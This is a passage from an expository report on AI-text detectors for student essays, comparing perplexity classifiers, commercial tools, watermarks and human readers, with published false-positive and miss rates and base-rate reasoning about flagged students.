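A testing company rarely knows which chatbot a candidate might use, and new ones keep appearing. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on essays from one model and tested them on essays from the others. A perplexity classifier trained on GPT-4o did very well on most models but poorly on Gemini 1.5 and the first Llama. When the researchers trained on models from 2023 and tested on models from 2024, classifiers based on language features worked much better than those based on perplexity. Detectors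 have to classify essays from unfamiliar models whenever a new chatbot comes out, so the method that works best on familiar models may be the wrong choice.

Hao repeated the experiment with seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the same two GRE questions. For each model, Hao trained a detector on 300 of its essays and 100 human essays, using perplexity measures from GPT-2. The test for each pairing used 100 AI essays and another 100 human ones. Hao reports the results as a matrix of AUCs, with a row for each detector and a column for each model that wrote the test essays. The matrix has this pattern:

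| Detector trained on | Tested on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini | Tested on o4-mini and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five models from GPT-4 to o3-mini | Above 0.8, often above 0.9 | Generally poor |
| o4-mini or GPT-5 | Poor | Strong |
| All seven models | Very good | Very good |

Every detector did well on essays from the model it was trained on. But a company that had trained its detector on GPT-4o essays and never updated it would have had trouble detecting GPT-5 essays, even though OpenAI made both models. Hao expects the gaps between different companies' models to be even larger.

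Hao recommends training on essays from every available model, and the bottom row supports this. But that row doesn't show that such a detector can catch essays from a new model, because all seven models in the test were also in its training data. A fairer test would leave one model out of the training data and check whether the detector caught that model's essays.

Given one AI essay and one human essay, a detector with an AUC above 0.8 could still rate the human essay as more likely to be AI-written up to a fifth of the time. If an exam board allowed only 1% of human essays to be flagged, the detector might catch only a small share of the AI essays.

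### The 2023–24 Kaggle contest

Vanderbilt University and the Learning Agency Lab ran a Kaggle contest, *LLM - Detect AI Generated Text*, from October 2023 to January 2024. The organisers had about 10,000 essays on seven questions, some written by students and some by various language models. They released the essays on two of the questions for training and hid the rest for the test. Students had written nearly all of the released essays, so entrants had to generate their own AI essays to train on.

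The contest was harder than the GRE tests because the essays answered unfamiliar questions and the organisers had not named the models that wrote them. But Kaggle ranked the entries by AUC, so entrants did not have to choose a threshold or decide how many false accusations would be acceptable. One popular approach also built its list of common word fragments from the hidden test essays, which the programs could read without labels while running. An exam board with thousands of scripts could do the same, but a teacher with a single suspicious essay could not.

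### Fine-tuned classifiers

The main commercial detectors use transformers that learn their own features from text labeled as human or AI. They are built much like the fine-tuned essay scorers, which learn from essays labeled with marks.

The only consistent difference between the two sets of texts must be whether a human or an AI wrote them, or the network may learn to detect some other difference. Adam and colleagues found a public dataset in which the human-written scientific papers were all in lower case, with odd spaces around the punctuation, while the AI versions had normal capitals. A detector trained on this dataset could score well by looking for capital letters.

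Pangram, a New York company, tries to keep its detector from relying on topic or length by using what it calls mirror prompts. Its 2024 report, by Emi and Spero, describes the method for a student essay. The company asks a language model to suggest a title for the essay, then asks for a new essay with that title and about the same length. It trains the network on both essays. Because they match in topic and length, the network has to learn from the writing.

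The company then looks for human texts that fool the network:

1. It trains a first version on about 360,000 texts.
2. It runs this version on a pool of human texts from 2021 or earlier, and collects the ones that the network wrongly calls AI.
3. It generates a mirror for each of these, adds both to the training set and trains the network again.
4. It repeats the process until the network stops improving.

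On human texts that Pangram had set aside, this reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%. The data included only 23,000 examples of student writing, compared with 15 million reviews, so Emi and Spero left student writing out of the search for hard examples. The company has since rebuilt the detector. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000.

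Turnitin's white paper describes how its 2024 version turned these predictions into a result for a whole essay. The network read a window of about five to ten sentences and gave it a score from 0 (very unlikely to be AI) to 1. Then the window moved forward by one sentence, and the network scored the new window. Each sentence got a weighted average of the scores of all the windows that included it, and the software labeled the sentence as AI if this average was above a threshold. If more than 20% of the sentences were above the threshold, the software labeled the document as AI-generated.

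In a made-up example with windows of three sentences, a student writes the first three sentences of a six-sentence passage and a chatbot writes the last three. The four windows get scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. If all windows count equally and the threshold is 0.5, the result is:

| Sentence | Author | Average window score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student | 0.10 | Human |
| 2 | Student | 0.35 | Human |
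| 3 | Student | 0.53 | AI |
| 4 | Chatbot | 0.83 | AI |
| 5 | Chatbot | 0.95 | AI |
| 6 | Chatbot | 1.00 | AI |

The software labels the third sentence as AI because that sentence shares two of its three windows with the chatbot's sentences. It therefore labels 67% of the passage as AI, although the chatbot wrote half of it. Turnitin changed the design in October 2026 to improve accuracy at transitions between human and AI writing, but the software still scores each sentence in the context of the surrounding text.

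GPTZero started with perplexity and burstiness and now also uses a neural network. It estimates the probabilities that a document is human, AI or mixed, and normally reports the most probable class instead of applying a single threshold. The company adjusts the probabilities beforehand to reduce false positives. Within the AI class, GPTZero tries to separate pure AI text from human text that a chatbot has polished.

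GPTZero would therefore count Paul's essay as AI, though ideally with the "polished" label. Adam and colleagues tested the label on 4,631 polished texts, and the detector applied it to 90% of them. It classified 247 of the others as AI without the label, 205 as human and 4 as mixed. Accuracy in practice may be lower, because the company's definition of polished text excludes texts that the chatbot barely changed or changed almost beyond recognition. Those are the hardest to classify, and a student who asks a chatbot to "improve" an essay can easily get one back.

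A detector with only two classes has no suitable class for Paul's essay. *SnapJudge (2026)*, which describes detectors for scientific papers, reports that its two-class versions could not distinguish polished human text from AI-generated text. The developers therefore added a third class.

Fine-tuned classifiers are less reliable on text unlike their training data, including the output of new chatbots. Turnitin's first detector, trained mainly on GPT-3.5 text, caught only 40% of documents written by GPT-4. Its successor, also trained on AI text reworded by paraphrasing software, caught 77%. Turnitin now lists many more models that it says it can detect, the latest released in March 2026. The detector may well catch essays from later models, but the company doesn't claim that it does.

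Detectors built on neural networks are hard to explain. Masrour (2026), an engineer at Pangram, describes networks like the company's own as "often black boxes" in *Pangram Space*. GPTZero shows which sentences contributed most to its result, and when Adam and colleagues deleted those sentences, the AI probability fell. A student can therefore see which sentences raised the score, but not why they did.

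### What a displayed percentage means

If Turnitin shows 40% on an essay, 40% of the sentences it evaluated scored above its threshold. Teachers could easily misread this as a 40% chance that the student cheated, which the software doesn't calculate.

Turnitin calculates its percentage from prose alone, ignoring headings, lists, tables and references, so a score of 40% may not mean 40% of the whole essay. A report with 40 sentences of prose and 20 bullet points gets 40% if 16 of the sentences are over the threshold. Turnitin doesn't process English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose. It says results for documents of only a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing", so an essay that the student partly wrote can be flagged as entirely AI.

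The percentage may also differ from the share a chatbot actually wrote. Turnitin sets its threshold high to protect human writers, so it misses some AI writing, and it says a document showing 50% could contain as much as 65%. It found more false positives among low scores, so since July 2024 it has shown an asterisk instead of any result from 1% to 19%. An asterisk means that some sentences in the essay were over the threshold, but the teacher can't see which ones or how many.

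Adam and colleagues point out that a 50% score from a two-class detector is ambiguous, since it could indicate certainty that half the text is AI-written or uncertainty about whether a chatbot wrote all of it. GPTZero's mixed class is meant to separate the two. Pangram instead reports what fractions of a document are human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts (2026)*, which describes informal trials of Pangram, warns that even these fractions are outputs of the detector, not independent measurements of who wrote what.

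The percentage can also depend on when the teacher ran the check. Turnitin updated its English detector in October 2025, February 2026 and October 2026, and it doesn't recalculate old reports. Similar essays submitted a term apart may have been checked by different versions of the detector, and either result could change if a teacher resubmitted the essay.

Whether a text is flagged also depends on which company's detector is used. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 it had labeled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. The comparison can't show which detector was right, because there was no separate record of how the journalists wrote the articles.

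Whether polishing raises the percentage depends on the tool. Turnitin reports that ordinary spelling and grammar corrections from Grammarly, a writing assistant, did not trigger its detector in most cases. The company expects its detector to flag text from Grammarly's generative features, such as paraphrasing. Paul could use Grammarly for both corrections and paraphrasing, and might not know that only the paraphrasing is likely to get him flagged.

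### If chatbots come to write like people

Some researchers have argued that detection must eventually fail because language models are trained to imitate human writing. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, review a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that sets a limit for any detector that works from the text alone:

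AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the model's writing differs from people's. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector can't have an AUC above 0.68. With a TV of 0.9, the limit is 0.995.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit is too pessimistic, because a detector can use more text. Small differences add up over many sentences, just as a coin's slight bias becomes obvious after enough tosses. In their formula, the amount of text needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between chatbot and human writing. If that distance halves, a detector needs about four times as much text to do equally well.

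That helps someone investigating a social media account with thousands of posts more than it helps a tutor with one essay. The tutor has only Dana's 1,500 words to work with and can't combine them with the rest of the class's essays, because each has a different author.

The limit doesn't seem to matter yet for unedited essays. GPTZero and Pangram both had an AUC of 0.999 on the essays in Adam and colleagues' test, which requires a TV of at least 0.955. The models that wrote those essays were far better writers than GPT-3.5, but their prose was still easy to distinguish from the human essays, so a chatbot can get better at writing without writing more like a student. These results are much less reassuring for essays that a student has edited, since each change moves the text closer to human writing.

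### Watermarks

A chatbot company could deliberately mark its text so that detectors don't have to rely on accidental differences. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark that makes a chatbot favour certain "green" tokens, chosen by a secret rule. Readers shouldn't notice the watermark, but a detector that has the rule can count the green tokens in a text and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

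Suppose half of all tokens are green. A 400-token text by a person would then contain about 200 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 260 is six standard deviations above that average and would occur by chance in about one human text in a billion. The examiner could set the threshold at four standard deviations above the average and almost never accuse an innocent student.

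If the student paraphrases half the essay, the new words will be green only as often as chance predicts. The total falls to about 230 green tokens, three standard deviations above the expected count, and the detector misses the watermark. It would catch the watermark in a longer essay. With 1,600 tokens, half of them paraphrased, the detector would find about 920 green tokens. The expected count would be 800 with a standard deviation of 20, so the result would again be six standard deviations above it.

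Watermarks control false positives much better than the other designs, because the examiner can calculate the chance of an accidental match without collecting any student essays. The calculation covers only accidental matches, so the examiner can't use it to tell whether a student used the chatbot for the whole essay with permission, or pasted in a long quotation from it and said so.

The bigger problem is that watermarking requires the chatbot maker's cooperation. Hao doubts that watermarks will be widely adopted, since nobody can add them to open models that people have already downloaded, and a student can choose a chatbot without one. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that the student wrote the text, although finding one is good evidence that a particular company's model produced it.

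### Comparison with a pool of AI essays

An exam board with a few fixed questions can also have chatbots answer each question many times and then check whether a candidate's essay resembles any of the answers. Hao and Michael Fauss developed a detector called GPTCollider that does this with a pool of, for example, 200 AI essays per question.

The method relies on chatbots repeating themselves. Zhong and colleagues compared the three-word sequences in essays that the same model had written on the same question. "Governments should fund basic research" contains three: "governments should fund", "should fund basic" and "fund basic research". The AI essays generally shared more of these sequences with each other than human essays did, although the AI essays were much more alike in meaning than in wording.

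The method compares the candidate's essay with the pool and returns the passages that overlap. The examiner decides how much overlap is enough for a flag, and should ignore phrases from the question, since every candidate is likely to repeat them. Because the method compares individual passages, it can sometimes detect a chatbot's paragraphs in an essay that the student has partly rewritten. Hao thinks that no general method can do this reliably, and presents the pool as a partial exception for standardised exams.

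Hao describes GPTCollider's results as promising but gives no error rates, so this is the least tested design here. It will miss essays from chatbots outside its pool, and it may miss essays from chatbots in the pool if the student used an unusual prompt. It is also impractical for most coursework, where students choose their own topics or teachers set new ones every year.

A pool of chatbot-written essays can give the examiner a matching text to inspect, as plagiarism software does. A student could have copied from a source that plagiarism software finds, but not from the pool, because nobody outside the exam board has seen it. A match with the pool can therefore only suggest that the student got a similar answer from a similar chatbot.

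## How often detectors are wrong

Published false positive rates for AI-text detectors range from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector, its version and threshold, and the kind of text. Detectors are easiest to test on human writing, because researchers can use texts from before ChatGPT's release and treat almost any flag as a mistake. They are hardest to test on essays that a chatbot has polished, because people disagree about how to classify them.

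### The 61% figure for non-native writers

The best-known false positive rate dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them. The same detectors flagged only 5% of 88 essays from the 2012 prize data, written by American eighth graders.

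All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays (20%), and at least one detector flagged 89. If the detectors' errors had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about 3% of cases at most. The detectors tended to be wrong about the same essays, so a tutor can't treat a flag from a second detector as independent confirmation of the first.

The detectors probably flagged the TOEFL essays because their wording was predictable. Most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, and the essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity (more predictable wording) than the rest. Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' word choices more like a native speaker's, and the average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

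Pangram, which sells a detector that was not in the study, objects that the researchers still counted these altered essays as human. This is a fair criticism of the second experiment, because ChatGPT had rewritten the American essays and some of the new flags may have been correct. But it doesn't explain why the TOEFL essays were flagged less often in the first experiment, since using ChatGPT should have made them more likely to be flagged.

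The comparison between the two groups is less reliable. The writers differed in age and task as well as native language, and a 13-year-old's misspellings are hard for a language model to predict. The gap of 56 percentage points may therefore be partly due to age and spelling. The sample was also small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

The detectors were the versions available on 15 March 2023. Their makers have since replaced them, but articles from 2026 still quote the figure. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) opens with it and calls international students "the group these tools misread most", in the present tense. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) also quotes it but warns that it may not apply to current systems.

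ETS published a larger study of the same question in August 2024. According to Pangram, it used around 2,000 GRE writing samples from non-native speakers and simple detectors the researchers trained themselves, partly on perplexity. The study tested these detectors on only one exam, so it can't show how commercial products perform on non-native speakers' writing.

Hao considers detection manageable in standardised exams but still an unsolved problem in open use.

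### Later tests on human writing

The main commercial detectors have done much better in more recent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. The passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews, so none were student essays. The paper also tested an open detector based on RoBERTa, which flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written at a threshold of 0.5.

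Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 published bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them on 200 human texts from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors.

Two tests used writing closer to coursework. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher describes running Pangram on 278 reading responses students wrote for a course before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on admissions essays their master's programme received before ChatGPT. The table shows the share of human texts each detector wrongly flagged.

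| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by published writers | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 mixed texts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* | 278 student reading responses | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
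| Isley and colleagues, "AI" label | Admissions essays, 2020–21 | 0.1% or less | 0.1% | Not tested |

None of these tests included Turnitin. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports a test of 192 texts in which Turnitin was right about 61% of the time and Originality 69%. Some of the texts mixed human and AI writing, and the overall figures don't separate false accusations from missed AI texts.

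A detector that makes no errors on n independent texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that the detector never makes mistakes. For the 278 reading responses, that limit is 1.1%, or one student in 93. For the 1,992 passages, it is 0.15%. Epoch AI's sample is weaker than its size suggests because it has five passages from each author, which aren't fully independent.

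In that sample, Originality wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction and about 1% of the blogs and scientific papers. A university that tested it only on lab reports could underestimate how often it would wrongly flag work in creative writing courses.

Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken TOEFL or IELTS. This is better evidence about current products than the 2023 study, particularly since GPTZero was one of the seven detectors that did badly then. The finding may not hold for every student, because applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many people still learning the language.

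### How errors add up over several essays

GPTZero gave its "AI" label with high confidence to only about 0.1% of essays in 2020 and 2021. Because each applicant to the programme submitted at least five essays, a larger share of applicants, 0.5 to 0.7%, had at least one essay labelled this way.

Pangram's error rates rose sharply when Isley and colleagues also counted its "mixed" label as a flag. By that count, it wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020, and 6.3% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. If errors occurred at random, the expected share of applicants with five essays each would be 1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵, or 6.8%. The actual share is close to that, so the errors seem to have been spread across many applicants rather than concentrated among a few with an unusual style.

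If that also holds for coursework, a small error rate can matter over a degree. A student who submits 40 essays to a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 18%.

### Open detectors and edited manuscripts

Free detectors vary far more than the main commercial ones. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each before and after professional editing. Because the author and content stayed the same, any change in the result should come from the editing. The table shows the false positive rates of six detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022.

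| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag essays as AI-written and MAGE less likely to. A student who pays an editor to make an essay sound more natural can't predict whether the changes will raise or lower the chance that a detector flags it.

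The very high rates reflect the thresholds as much as the detectors. In *Who Writes What* (2025), the open detector GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Park and colleagues used each detector as its makers had published it, without adjusting the threshold for academic prose. Their test fairly represents what a teacher would get from a free download, but not how well the method could work. Their study also had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether the detectors treated non-native writers worse.

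In an Authors Guild test of human-written texts, some detectors classified every text correctly and others misclassified every one, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

### Polished writing

The results for polished essays like Paul's are much less reassuring. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half were from 2013 to 2015, and the rest were from 2023 to 2025.

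The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each abstract. For one, it polished the abstract alone. For another, it polished the abstract with the full article as background. For the last, it wrote a new abstract from the article. With a threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged these shares:

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
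|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Polished, abstract alone | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| Polished, with the article | 80% | 45% | 82% | 51% |
| New abstract from the article | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

The older abstracts give the cleaner test because they were written before chatbots existed. Pangram flagged none of the 306 originals, but it flagged nearly two thirds of them after Gemini polished them. Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. On the recent abstracts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of polished versions Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

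The detectors were right that a model had reworded the text, so whether these flags are errors depends on whether the rules allow polishing.

Three limits affect how well the study applies to Paul. The texts were published abstracts, not student essays. The labels were proxies, since the researchers didn't know how the recent abstracts had been written. The edits also went beyond grammar correction, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes. Detectors might well flag students less often if they only have a tool fix commas.

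### Differences between disciplines

The flag rates on the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 varied widely by subject:

| Discipline | Originals, Pangram | Originals, GPTZero | Polished, Pangram | Polished, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2% | 1% | 74% | 46% |
| Computer science | 10% | 6% | 70% | 36% |
| Political science | 24% | 15% | 86% | 54% |
| Theology | 27% | 15% | 92% | 58% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that detector errors follow a pattern and that universities should expect higher error rates outside the sciences. They link this pattern to writing style. Detector scores tended to be higher in texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, and lower in texts with more numbers and symbols.

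In the study's data, neither detector flagged any of the 152 original political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If the normal prose of these subjects looked like AI writing, the detectors should have flagged some of them too. Chatbot use by recent authors therefore seems a more likely cause of most of the flags on newer original abstracts, though academic style may also have changed. The subjects' normal style is a stronger explanation for the flags on the polished versions, because Gemini polished the abstracts in every subject the same way and the rates still differed.

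### Other tests of light editing

In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), researchers asked Llama 2, a much older model, to make extremely minor improvements to human-written texts. ZeroGPT then flagged 32% of the samples, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. GPTZero was stricter than Pangram in this test but more lenient in Karr and colleagues' study. The two studies used different editing models, prompts and detector versions, so neither ranking shows which company's detector is stricter in general.

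Academic conferences have the same problem when they allow reviewers to polish their reports with a chatbot but not to generate them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors, two of them commercial, on such reviews. Even when the researchers gave reviewers the benefit of the doubt by counting a "mixed" result as human, the detectors would still flag far too many who had followed the rules.

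According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram reports a very different result for its newest version, with only 0.01% of polished student writing getting the label "fully AI". That figure leaves out essays that Pangram calls AI-assisted. Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini made the edits, which may have been lighter than those in Karr and colleagues' study. The low figure helps Paul if his tutor looks at the label, but it helps much less if his university treats any result other than "human" as suspicious.

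### Missed AI writing

The best commercial detectors rarely miss an essay like Dana's, which a chatbot wrote from a simple request. Epoch AI tested detectors on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading models in mid-2026. Each model wrote 99 passages from a simple request and another 99 imitating particular authors. The table shows the share of passages each detector missed.

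| AI passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitation, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitation, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitation, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitation, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Scientific writing was the hardest for all three, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for personal style. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, almost half, but that rate is very rough because there were so few passages.

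*Synthetic Sources?* found that Pangram and GPTZero missed none of 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These texts also came from plain requests. Newer models have since replaced most of the models in both tests, and the detectors have changed too.

Error rates also depend on the language of the essay. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 missed 29% of AI texts in languages other than English, and that an open detector missed 64% of the same texts. A low miss rate on English essays is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well in a French or Korean course.

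In Karr and colleagues' study, rewriting software made to evade detectors reduced the share of AI versions flagged to below 4%. Detectors are therefore more likely to catch students who made no effort to hide their cheating.

### Human readers as detectors

Evidence suggests that teachers and other university staff often fail to recognise a chatbot's writing, although teachers often believe they can. In the University of Reading exam study by Scarfe and colleagues, markers did not flag 94% of the AI scripts, but nobody had asked them to judge each script's authorship.

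The five admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment judged whether each essay was more likely written by a human or by AI. The researchers didn't know who had written the essays, so they compared the officers' judgments with GPTZero's. The two matched more often than would be expected by chance. When officers thought an essay was more likely human, GPTZero's result matched 70% of the time, and when they leaned towards AI, it matched 68% of the time. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

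Some people are far better than others at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid readers to judge non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a chatbot wrote the other half on the same topics. On a first batch of 60, four readers who rarely used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%.

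The inexperienced readers didn't realize how poorly they did. They rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experienced group. Many took unusual words or a neutral tone as signs of AI, and thought people were more likely than chatbots to write grammatically. A tutor with these beliefs would suspect Alice because she writes carefully. The experienced readers looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic conclusions, and words and phrases that chatbots overuse.

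The five experienced readers then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. This matched the best commercial detector in the study and beat the others. But usually only one person marks a student's essay, and the readers' individual accuracy varied widely. Across all 300 articles, they caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human ones. The weakest reader caught about 90% of the articles by older models but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model. Another reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch.

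The experienced group was also hand-picked. After one reader did almost perfectly in a pilot, Russell and colleagues recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All nine readers were native English speakers, and they judged professional journalism. A lecturer who uses ChatGPT every day might not do as well on first-year essays, particularly those by students still learning English.

A panel is also expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so five readers cost $10 per text. Jabarian and Imas put the average price of a commercial detector's check at between 2 and 6 cents. But readers, unlike most detectors, can point to a sentence and explain what bothered them, which gives the student a chance to answer.

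### Why vendors and outside testers get different rates

The error rates vendors advertise are usually lower than those in critical studies, but both can be accurate, partly because they come from different kinds of text. eesel AI notes that Pangram 4's false positive rate of one in 24,000 comes from a million samples of FineWeb, a collection of English web text. An outside test supports that rate for web pages, though not for student essays. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a period when the researchers expected no AI text.

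The company's earlier false positive rates varied with the type of text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 0.02% on academic writing in English, 0.17% on academic writing that had gone through Google Translate and 0.49% on poetry. Even by the vendor's own figures, a student who drafts an essay in another language and translates it with software is more than eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one who writes in English.

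Error rates also depend on the length of the text. In Jabarian and Imas's main results, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and none of the résumés, which averaged about 790. An error rate measured on full essays may therefore not apply when a teacher checks short answers.

Comparisons between vendors are often less reliable than they seem. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of about 1% when it launched its detector, according to Do. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* compares Turnitin's later claim of 0.51% on academic writing with Pangram's own figure of 0.004%. But Pangram took Turnitin's figure from Turnitin's white paper and did not run both detectors on the same essays, so differences between the texts could explain part of the gap.

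A detector's threshold can greatly change how many AI-written passages it misses. In Jabarian and Imas's results, Originality missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 at a threshold of 0.5. With a separate threshold for each genre, it missed no more than about 4% in any genre. The best threshold for novels was 0.0032.

The researchers chose these thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, so every detector looks better than it would on new texts. A tutor couldn't choose them without a large set of essays of known authorship. Jabarian and Imas therefore also propose a "policy cap", in which a university sets the highest false positive rate it will accept, then compares how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without a loss of detection. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, but one error in 1,992 passages is already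 0.05%, so their sample is too small to show whether a detector would stay within that cap.

Testers disagree about how to count results such as "mixed" or "lightly AI-assisted". In Pangram's figures for version 3.0, only 0.0064% of human-written essays were labeled "fully AI-generated", but 0.16%, or 25 times as many, got some label other than "fully human". The company can accurately advertise the lower rate, even though a student may also have to explain a "lightly AI-assisted" label.

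Epoch AI counted a "mixed" result on an AI passage as a miss. Counting it as a detection would have reduced Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10% to 6%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) counted every label except "fully human" as a detection, so its miss rates will look lower than Epoch AI's for the same performance, and its false positive rates higher.

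Pangram 3.3 made no errors on the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study, and its makers say this release reduced false positives on non-native writing. Masrour and colleagues warn against trusting any public test as a current measure, because a company can easily train on it, and these essays have been online with their labels since 2023. Even if Pangram was not trained on them, zero errors on only 91 essays would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

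Vendors advise against using their detectors on some texts. Pangram says that bullet points, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations are more prone to false positives, and recommends removing headers and instructions before a check. Isley and colleagues removed essay questions, headers and leftover formatting from the admissions essays they studied. The detectors' labels then changed on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Many tutors will upload the file as submitted, with the essay question still at the top.

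## How institutions, courts and regulators act on flags and machine grades

The chance that a flagged student is innocent depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human-written essays and on how many of the essays came from a chatbot, which a university rarely knows. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, that chance can be higher than 1%.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The table shows the results if chatbots wrote 20% of the essays and if they wrote 2%.

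| | 20% AI-written | 2% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 1,600 | 160 |
| Human-written essays | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 62% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. But when few students cheat, it has few AI-written essays to catch and more honest ones to flag by mistake. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the same answer for any detector:

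share of flags that are correct = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of essays that are AI-written (the base rate), s is the share of those the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate.

The base rate varies a lot between settings. If only one essay in 1,000 is AI-written, as might happen in a supervised exam, the same detector would produce 8 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. A lecturer who checks only essays that already look odd starts from a higher base rate than one who checks the whole class. Surveys don't provide the base rate. For example, 12% of British undergraduates told the Higher Education Policy Institute that they had put AI text directly into assessed work, but this doesn't show what share of essays contained it.

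A lower false positive rate means a larger share of flags are correct. GPTZero wrongly labeled as "AI" about 0.1% of the older admissions essays that Isley and colleagues checked. At that rate, the right-hand column would have about 10 wrong flags instead of 98, and 94% of flags would be correct.

### Forty honest essays

If a detector has a 1% chance of falsely flagging each essay and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays without a chatbot has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

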